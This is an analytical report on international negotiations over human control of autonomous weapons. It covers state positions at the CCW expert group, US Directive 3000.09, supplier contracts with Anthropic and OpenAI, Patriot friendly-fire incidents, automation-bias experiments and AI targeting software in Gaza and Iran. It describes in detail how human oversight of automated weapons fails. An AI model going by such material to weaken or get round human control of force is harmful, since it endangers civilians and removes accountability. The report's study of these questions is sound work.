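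A gunner can't cancel a shell in flight, but artillery is still lawful, so Article 57 can't require a means of recall for every weapon. Article 57 gives a stronger reason to require one when a weapon will search for so long that people could easily receive new information and act on it. Norway did not propose a number of minutes, but it did support a limit on the number of engagements, after which a person would have to reconsider and authorise the weapon again. A limit of one engagement would not have helped at the farm, because the munition's only strike is the one that needs to be stopped.

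Pakistan noticed that its position was closer to the American one than it appeared. The United States had said that people need to give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but asked what "giving effect" required. If it meant only that people must act with care and diligence, a careful commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

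Suppose the commander without a radio link checks the latest pictures, consults a lawyer, sets a strict time limit and keeps asking for news of the area. The commander has not been careless, but still has no way to respond when the report about the families arrives. A court might reasonably acquit the commander, and the weapon would also pass a standard that covers only how people behave. It would fail Pakistan's standard, which also covers what the weapon allows people to do.

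A requirement that people have the capacity to intervene need not mean a radio link in every case. Most of the measures Pakistan described as human control, such as setting the area and duration, take place before launch. If the munition searched for only five minutes, people might have little need to recall it. Under Pakistan's position, as under Norway's, it is hard to say how short the search must be for limits set in advance to replace a means of intervention.

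Later that afternoon, the United States responded to Ireland's concern about long delays. It suggested adding a measure under which people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, "to the extent feasible". Three other measures would always be necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How thorough an assessment had to be would depend on the time available.

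This was a real concession to Ireland, since it recognised that people may need to act after activation. The crew with a link would have to call off the strike, but the munition without a link would probably still be acceptable, because cancelling its attack is not feasible after launch. The outcome then depends on whether feasibility covers the choice of weapon. If the commander had both versions and chose the one without a link, it would be odd to excuse the result by saying that nobody could intervene. The American proposal, as its delegate read it out, did not address that choice.

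### The machine, the safeguards or the effects

The United Kingdom understood Portugal's concern that control must be human, but regarded human mechanisms as one part of a larger set of controls needed to comply with IHL. Some of these controls apply to people, through command and legal responsibility, while others apply to the weapon and the environment in which people use it. The UK thought that focusing on a single responsibility at one point in a weapon's life would overlook the rest of these controls. It wanted the paragraph to explain how "measures of control" give effect to the legal judgements that people make about an attack.

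That is a fair description of how armed forces work, and it includes safeguards that people can miss when they debate the launch. Testers should find out how often the munition confuses radars, and instructors should teach the crew when not to use it. At the farm, however, all of those safeguards could work without preventing the strike. The munition would identify the right kind of radar, inside the authorised area and period, after a properly trained crew had launched it. Having many safeguards would not help, because none of them would account for the families' arrival.

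Britain's emphasis on measures that give effect to judgements could lead to the same conclusion, because the commander would have to ask which measure would stop the strike if civilians arrived. But Britain also stressed that the law concerns expected effects, and the commander in this case expected none on civilians. If "judgement" means only the commander's judgement before launch, the munition without a link is acceptable under the British approach.

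The ICRC agreed with Ireland, Switzerland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. It held that the law does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. In the ICRC's view, this requirement follows from existing rules on attacks and is not a new standard.

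On this view, the commander's main obligation arises before launch and covers the whole three-hour search. If there has been fighting near the town for days and the only safe road passes the farm, the arrival of civilians is foreseeable, and the commander should shorten the search, choose a different area or use the version with a link. If the same munition searches an uninhabited island, civilians may have no realistic way to arrive, and the lack of a link matters much less. Control over effects therefore explains why a weapon can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another, which a rule about the machine alone cannot explain.

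The approach has more trouble with events nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the town had been quiet for months and the shelling was a surprise. The commander anticipated the effects as well as anyone could and set limits that seemed adequate. As far as anyone could tell, the weapon's effects were under control at one o'clock, but by two they no longer were, and people would need some way to stop the weapon to restore control. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature, as the ICRC (2026) sought in its working paper, would not solve the problem either, because the radar remains such an objective when civilians gather around it.

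The ICRC partly answered this by treating all the accompanying measures as mandatory, including the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time, although their details could vary. It argued that this was a modest demand, because the draft required only that users be able to take such steps, not that they always take them. It also shared New Zealand's concern that compliance had to continue into the attack and not end with the determination.

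The ICRC found its idea of control over effects in both the chair's proposal and Ireland's. This makes the idea useful for reaching agreement but a poor way to choose between the proposals, which differ most when the commander's expectations turn out to be wrong.

### What the adopted report settled

On the evening of 1 September, in den Bosch told delegates that they were not in a very comfortable position on these paragraphs. Delegates continued informal consultations the next evening. When he presented a revised draft on 3 September, he said that many delegations could accept the paragraph but some still had concerns, according to the United Nations transcript. He planned another informal discussion for that night. The group adopted the report late on 4 September, or early the next day according to Human Rights Watch.

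The report settled on the order "control and human judgement", which the United States, Israel and Britain had all supported. It also tied the requirement to international law applicable in armed conflict. The United States had proposed similar language to replace the chair's broader reference to international law, and had pointed out that the CCW's preamble used it. Norway had thought the two versions meant much the same thing.

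When in den Bosch summarised the report for the Review Conference's preparatory committee, he did not say whether people must still be able to intervene after launch, according to the United Nations transcript. He made clear that the group agreed on a human role, but his account does not resolve the case of the farm. Agreeing that control may be indirect would not resolve it either, because Ireland and Israel both accepted indirect control but disagreed about what had to remain possible afterwards.

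In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye states for the record that the report does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Ireland's proposal had also ruled out constant direct control, so Türkiye's statement does not by itself exclude a duty to keep some means of stopping the weapon. It does allow a state to say that no person needs to supervise the munition for the whole three hours.

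Another part of Türkiye's position is harder to reconcile with Ireland's. On 1 September, Türkiye argued that weapons must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete their missions when jamming or cyberattacks disrupt communications. In its closing statement, it said the report permits autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised.

Suppose the commander chose the munition with a radio link, but the enemy jams the link at five past two. If the munition keeps searching, it works like the version without a link, and the crew can't act on the news about the families. If it ditches as soon as it loses contact, the strike does not happen, but an enemy with a jammer can defeat every munition of that type. China mentioned that some small systems already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. A state that wants people to remain able to stop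 an attack would choose that setting, at least near a town, while one that puts completing the mission first would let the munition fly on, relying on the decision its commander made at one o'clock.

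## Why do some governments refuse to make human control a legal requirement?

The United States had a written policy on autonomous weapons before Article 36 coined "meaningful human control", and that policy sets a different standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued on 21 November 2012, requires designers to make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have defended that phrase in Geneva ever since. Russia and Israel have also opposed a requirement of human control, partly for their own reasons.

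### What the American directive requires

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the GGE, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner could manually, and US officials expected more such cases as autonomous functions improved. The term therefore sets no fixed minimum, and the human role can shrink without any change of policy.

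Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input.

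The United States used the example of a ceasefire to explain the purpose of that last rule. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, a strike on the authorised target can become an "unintended engagement". The commander of the munition at the farm had much the same problem. The directive's remedy is a time limit, but this doesn't stop a munition that still has two of its three hours left when the ceasefire begins.

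The U.S. Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the phrase about human judgement, adds geographic and other constraints to the existing time limit, and includes the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these principles calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The Pentagon called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about these weapons.

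The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. New ones generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. Even an unsupervised weapon that targets people could be fielded with these approvals. The exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by striking objects, not people. The directive doesn't cover mines.

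Even officers have misread the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank, quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said the policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. The commentary calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026, a department official gave a similar assurance, listing "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" among the established policies, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 version of the policy contains no such rule. It has a separate category for autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, which implies that others may run without supervision.

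The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be the latest. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who proposed a definition of meaningful human control with Scharre in 2015 and was later responsible for updating the directive, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first in the weapons they deploy.

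### Control without judgement

The United States objects to the word "control" partly because an operator who approves strikes by reflex may control every aspect of a weapon while exercising hardly any judgement. It argued in 2018 that automation can improve the operator's judgement by taking over basic tasks and leaving time to understand the wider situation.

Software can also carry out human intentions by taking control away from people. The United States gives the example of a US Air Force system that detects when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over from the pilot, pulls up and then returns control. It has helped prevent crashes by pilots who were in full control of their aircraft.

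In the American model, people can finish exercising their judgement before launch. A commander can confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex. The weapon then doesn't need to tell one target from another, and using it resembles shelling the complex with artillery. A commander can also have the weapon target a signature that civilian objects don't normally have, such as the frequencies of an enemy radar. In both cases the commander makes the legal assessment and the machine only carries it out.

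This argument shows that control is not sufficient. Most campaigners would agree, since two years earlier Roff and Moyes had used almost the same example of a person pressing a button to explain why control must be meaningful. But the argument doesn't show that control is unnecessary. In the farm example, a commander without a radio link could correctly judge that the strike had become unlawful but could not act on that judgement.

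The aircraft example is also of limited help, because engineers could build that system around a goal practically every pilot shares, avoiding the ground. But whether to strike a radar depends on who is nearby and what the strike would achieve, and reasonable officers may disagree about both.

Much of the working paper is about manual control, meaning the hardware people use to steer and fire weapons. The United States argued that discussing how people operate one weapon by hand would teach diplomats little about another. That is true, but few campaigners demand manual control. Elsewhere the paper uses "control" approvingly, saying that smart weapons have "increased the degree of control that States exercise over the use of force". Its examples are Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on targets that people have identified, and the HARM anti-radar missile and SMArt 155 artillery shell,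 which sense categories of target. The United States therefore did not object to people controlling force, but it did object to making control of the weapon a legal test. On that point it is not far from the ICRC, which asks for control over effects.

Roff went further in a second briefing for diplomats, in December 2016, arguing that "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" mean essentially the same thing. As Roff recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, both place the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons. American military doctrine also has concepts of control. "Positive control" is the assurance that forces will carry out authoritative instructions, and "negative control" is the prevention of unauthorised use.

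Even if Roff is right, the thirteen-year argument over "judgement" and "control" matters because the two words lend themselves to different legal consequences. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch was willing to accept either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but it wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack it. Judgement is something a person does, so it is hard to say that a weapon lacks it, although a badly designed weapon can make it impossible. Control depends on what the weapon allows people to do, so an inspector might examine a munition with no radio link and conclude that people can't control it adequately. A government that wants to keep such munitions therefore has good reason to prefer "judgement".

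### "Good faith human judgement and care"

By the end of 2025, the rolling text contained both "judgement" and "control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says the chair had also moved the two terms from the part on existing international humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move partly accommodated governments that denied existing law required human control, but it also made control look more like a new obligation, which those governments opposed.

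Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" at the session of 2–6 March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that the US wording was too weak to protect civilians or uphold international law.

"Good faith" protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, because the test is whether they honestly believed an attack was lawful. "Care" adds that they must have made some effort to find out. Both words describe how a person behaves, and neither requires what Pakistan later called capacity, so a careful commander could comply fully while using a munition that nobody could recall.

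Taken alone, the phrase is also weaker than the Pentagon's own directive, which requires realistic testing, limits on time and area, and procedures for switching off a weapon's functions. The United States offered other states less than it asks of its own forces because, as it had argued in 2018, any international standard might be obsolete soon after governments adopted it. It had said that governments should therefore exchange good practices and review their own weapons.

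NSPM-11 supports that argument to some extent. If the Pentagon needs to review its directive every year to keep up with AI, a treaty that takes years to amend will struggle to do so. But the memorandum also shows why other governments may not want to rely on American policy. The president ordered a rewrite within 90 days, and no other country had a say in it.

*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a largely sympathetic analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, illustrates the American standard with a destroyer in the Red Sea. The crew launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. AI identifies and tracks the vessel, and an operator must judge whether to authorise the attack. This is a reasonable use of the weapon, but it doesn't test the difference between the two standards, because an operator who can refuse the attack has control as well as judgement.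 A better test would be a munition that chose among several vessels after the destroyer had lost contact with it.

The risk of losing communications is a large part of the military case. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American forces must prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It objects to the phrase "in the loop" because it implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have. It would instead emphasise the judgement of the person who authorises force before launch. This is a serious argument against requiring a radio link everywhere. It is less persuasive against Norway's or Pakistan's position in September, since both allowed short searches under strict limits.

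### Is existing law enough?

In 2025, Russia objected that the earlier phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", had no general relation to international law and was too subjective, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel and the United States also opposed the phrase. Its supporters included Australia, Brazil, Germany and Britain, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful".

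The 1907 convention on sea mines mentions control over weapons, so it is not literally true that IHL never does. The United States made a more careful claim in 2018, that the CCW and its protocols do not seek to enhance human control "as such", but to ensure that armed forces distinguish targets, avoid excessive harm and take feasible precautions. Control can serve those purposes, but in the American view it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The mine convention is consistent with this view, since its drafters cared about control only as a way to protect shipping.

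The complaint about subjectivity is weak because the laws of war already rely on subjective terms. Proportionality requires a commander to decide whether civilian harm would be "excessive", and precautions depend on what is "feasible". Armed forces have applied both words for decades with the help of manuals, lawyers and occasional court cases. US policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012.

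Türkiye accepted the word "control" in the September report on the understanding that it added nothing to existing IHL, and Russia accepted it on the understanding that each state decides what form control takes. Accepting the word on these terms has much the same legal result as refusing it. India's position on control is harder to determine. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, lists India among the states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition, but that dispute was about which weapons the text covers, not how people should control them.

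Varella reports that Pakistan answered the legal objection in March 2026 by arguing that delegates should ask whether the safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, rather than whether a word had appeared in IHL before. The ICRC told the same session that the text should go beyond restating existing rules by clarifying how they apply to autonomous weapons and adding specific measures for the problems these weapons raise.

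The CCW's protocol on mines supports this reply, because it added technical requirements to general rules that already applied. If a general rule made specific ones redundant, most of the convention's protocols would have been unnecessary. A government can still argue that a particular new rule is badly designed, but the rule being new is not a good enough reason to oppose it.

Russia, Israel and the United States have also questioned whether autonomous weapons are special enough to need their own rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 1*. Switzerland replied that ten years of talks had rested on the understanding that they were, and that designers were building machines to make "decisions" about life and death that only human beings had made until then. The quotation marks are sensible, given Lundgren and Wood's warning about that word. Even without the word,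 the Swiss point holds for weapons whose users don't know which object they will strike, but it also holds for mines, so it doesn't by itself show that autonomous weapons are new.

According to the United Nations transcript of the March session's closing meeting, Belgium's delegate said that military commanders need a clear framework because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong. That reason should appeal to armed forces. Defence companies and developers wanted guidance too, since they could also face legal claims. Existing law requires the farm commander to take feasible precautions but doesn't specify whether a three-hour search without a radio link is acceptable, so the commander may not find out until facing prosecution. Russia and the United States are right that the present rules apply, but this doesn't help an officer apply them to a weapon for which there is no settled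 practice.

Governments similarly disagree about whether autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. In 2018 the United States denied that they do, arguing that machines "are not intervening moral agents", so the people who use them remain responsible, with or without manual control. GGE chair In den Bosch told Le Poidevin in March 2026 that other governments want new rules because they see gaps in existing law, which binds states and individuals but not machines.

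The American answer is correct about who owes the duties, but a court might still be unable to convict anyone, since the commander may have been unable to foresee the unlawful strike. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation at the September session wanted to keep "human control" partly for this reason, arguing that the concept is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. A duty to keep control would give prosecutors something specific to examine, such as whether the commander had a means of recall and used it.

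According to the Lieber Institute's summary, American delegations also argue that fixed standards could put their forces at a disadvantage against adversaries who face no such constraints. This is a good argument against adopting standards alone, but a treaty would also bind the adversaries that joined it, so the argument then depends on whether they would join and comply. Compliance would be hard to check, because a software update could turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that doesn't, with no visible change. But the United States already accepts the risk that its enemies will break the rules on distinction and proportionality, which it follows whether or not they do.

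Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, who wrote the analysis, think the American model may offer real flexibility but could become "more formal than substantive" unless the United States adds minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control for high-risk functions. Stricter control for high-risk functions resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, and would bring back the fixed minimum that the phrase "appropriate levels" was meant to avoid.

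### The same word in a contract

A few weeks before the March session, the Defense Department had a similar dispute with one of its suppliers. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, prohibits customers from using it for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The department pressed the company to change those terms, and it refused. Varella quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that the means of overseeing them properly "don't exist today". The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk".

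Amodei objected to the technology of early 2026, and his objection would weaken as models became more reliable. Someone who holds that a person must decide on each attack would object even to a perfect model. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful use", a condition that applies the American position in Geneva to procurement. If IHL doesn't require human control, using the model in a weapon without human control can be lawful, and the supplier cannot forbid it.

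Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The litigation concerns the government's power over its suppliers, so it won't settle how much human control the law of war requires.

OpenAI, a rival company, announced an agreement with the department a few hours after the designation. Under the reported wording, which Varella quotes with some caution, the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if a law, a regulation or "Department policy requires human control". This restriction depends on another rule requiring human control, although it sounds like the protection Anthropic wanted.

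Suppose the Pentagon wants the model to assign targets to a group of loitering munitions, with nobody approving each strike. Testers have tried the system under realistic conditions, the senior officials have signed off, and a commander has chosen the area and the hours. This satisfies the 2023 directive, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement. The clause applies only if a law, regulation or policy also requires human *control*. The United States has told other governments for years that IHL does not require it, and its 2018 paper carefully distinguishes control from judgement. On the government's own reading, the clause would not apply to these munitions.

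OpenAI could argue for a more generous reading, in which "human control" is shorthand for whatever human role the directive requires. The clause would then turn the directive's requirements, such as testing and procedures for deactivation, into contractual duties, and the company could complain of a breach if the department skipped them. But the department would still decide what level of judgement was appropriate, and could decide that choosing the area and hours was enough.

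The company's protection may also depend on which version of "Department policy" the clause means. If it means the policy at the time of use, the government can change that protection by revising Directive 3000.09. If it means the policy on the day of signing, the 2023 text, which requires human judgement, still applies to the contract.

The word "independently" is also open to interpretation. If an operator approves every target, even within two seconds, that might be enough to show that the model was not directing the weapon independently. "Autonomous weapons" could also be read narrowly, to cover only the munition and not the software that assigns its targets. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want to update the directive's definition to cover such software, because it can select and engage targets in the sense the directive describes. Their change would subject the model itself to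 the directive's reviews, but it would not add a requirement for human control.

Suppliers have also lost some ways to enforce such terms. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 bars them from disabling deployed models without approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that the memorandum also requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. A company that discovers a breach and can't withdraw its model has little recourse except a lawsuit, though the government has a fair point that an army can't depend on a weapon that a private company might switch off in battle.

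Varella reports that several academics, including Schwarz and Assaad, concluded that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands. Congress could provide another check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Such a law would be harder to rewrite than a directive, but it would still use the Pentagon's word, "judgment", so it would not clearly trigger a clause that depends on "human control". The bill also doesn't specify what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS.

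## How does human control hold up in practice?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot batteries formally had direct control of their weapons. Patriot is a radar-guided system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. Patriots nevertheless shot down two friendly aircraft in that war, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

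### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the same two errors with some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. By that measure, Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,500.

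Software can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong nearly one time in five when it fires, because real targets are rare. An operator who has watched the system ignore thousands of friendly aircraft has good reason to trust it, but that record is little help in judging whether the next alarm is real.

In the first incident, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

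Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

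An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the crews' performance, thought the board was judging in hindsight. The officer had a switch that controlled whether the weapon fired, but either did not know or had forgotten what it would do in that mode.

Hawley attributes much of the trouble to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, but he doesn't put most of the blame on the operators. Prewar tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army drilled its crews in routines, gave key posts to inexperienced people, and encouraged them to trust the system "without question".

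This evidence calls for some caution because the Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and Hawley, who had warned the Army about automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, was explaining accidents he believed he had predicted. Still, the board reached a similar conclusion, that the operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks but badly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

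The board's remedy was to give operators more oversight and control. The Army later added oversight to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training. Hawley is less hopeful than the board. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then making a sound decision within seconds.

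### From controlling to supervising

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems, including Patriot, and looks closely at four that shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". Operators have little to do for most of a shift, but in an emergency they must quickly find a mistake in a calculation they did not make.

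One proposal sets three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack, besides the ability to abort it. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of trusting it too much. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready plainly did not meet the first condition, and the crews' training had not prepared them for the third.

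Bode and Watts also argue that air-defence systems have quietly lowered expectations of human control. At least 89 armed forces use them, and governments usually treat them as unproblematic because they operate under strict limits. If diplomats take the operators' present role as an example of adequate control, a treaty could approve the arrangement that failed in 2003.

The four cases can't show how often operators fail, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. When an operator correctly overrules the machine, there is no accident to study. The cases do show that the ability to abort is not enough by itself.

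Operators can also trust a machine too little, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. As Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More direct human control would not have helped the passengers, because the crew already decided whether to fire.

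Newer accidents are harder to interpret. Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, killing no one. According to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), most people blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If a fighter pilot fired, the incident has little to do with how missile crews supervise automation.

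### How readily do people follow wrong advice?

Researchers can measure things in experiments that they can't measure from accidents, because they know when the machine is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a partly obscured picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an adviser and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it was extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

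Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

However, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure of what they saw might sensibly defer to a well-tested adviser. The experiment shows who is most easily swayed, but the rate of switching doesn't measure how often they were wrong to switch.

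Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

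| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets did much better on both measures. The last row is more relevant to weapons, because the row above it also counts rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. The cadets failed to catch about one in twelve wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues also found the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which suggests they were weighing the advice instead of obeying it.

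The finding about distrust is less reliable. The researchers classify 44% of the cadets' rounds as algorithm aversion, meaning that the cadet rejected correct advice. But their count of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the cadet already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice, and the 44% figure would greatly overstate cadets' distrust.

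The experiment also differs from real targeting in ways that probably make operators look better. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a drone operator with a red box on the screen sees the machine's answer first. They were students working for a small course bonus, not soldiers tired from a long shift. They could not make errors of omission, such as overlooking a target because the machine raised no alarm. The comparison group had taken the test three years earlier, in 2022, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training explains the difference.

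They present the study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little military research to check it against. Research on civilians gives reasons for doubt. One review they cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, so more accurate software can make the people supervising it worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Training doesn't remove the problem either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

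### Software that recommends targets

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System recommend targets to people. They are not autonomous weapons, because people decide whether to strike and use separate weapons to do it. They still matter to the dispute because many campaigners want a human to decide on each attack, and the way people use this software can show whether that decision is more than a reflex.

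The Israeli army has used Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think this was probably incorrect. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike, under Israel's rules of engagement.

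The two accounts describe different failures. Direct control failed if operators had only seconds for each name, but if commanders accepted too low a level of confidence, the failure came earlier, in the kind of limit that Wood relies on for nonphysical control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders accept 90% confidence and the software's estimates are accurate. About 100 of every 1,000 people it recommends at that level are not combatants. Even operators who spend an hour on each name will find those 100 only if they have information that the software did not use.

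The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them.

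A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, which doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each one. Fifty reviewers working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war. These accounts don't report how long a responsible person spent examining each recommendation, which is the figure needed to settle the matter. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

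Maven also reduces the number of people involved. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven before 2026 matched, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Ekelhof based the case for distributed control on the many analysts, lawyers and planners who examine a target before a pilot takes off. If software does most of their work, fewer people can notice that something is wrong.

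On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and reports that American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations. Those reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final decision, but this is his opinion and not a finding. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the results of its inquiry.

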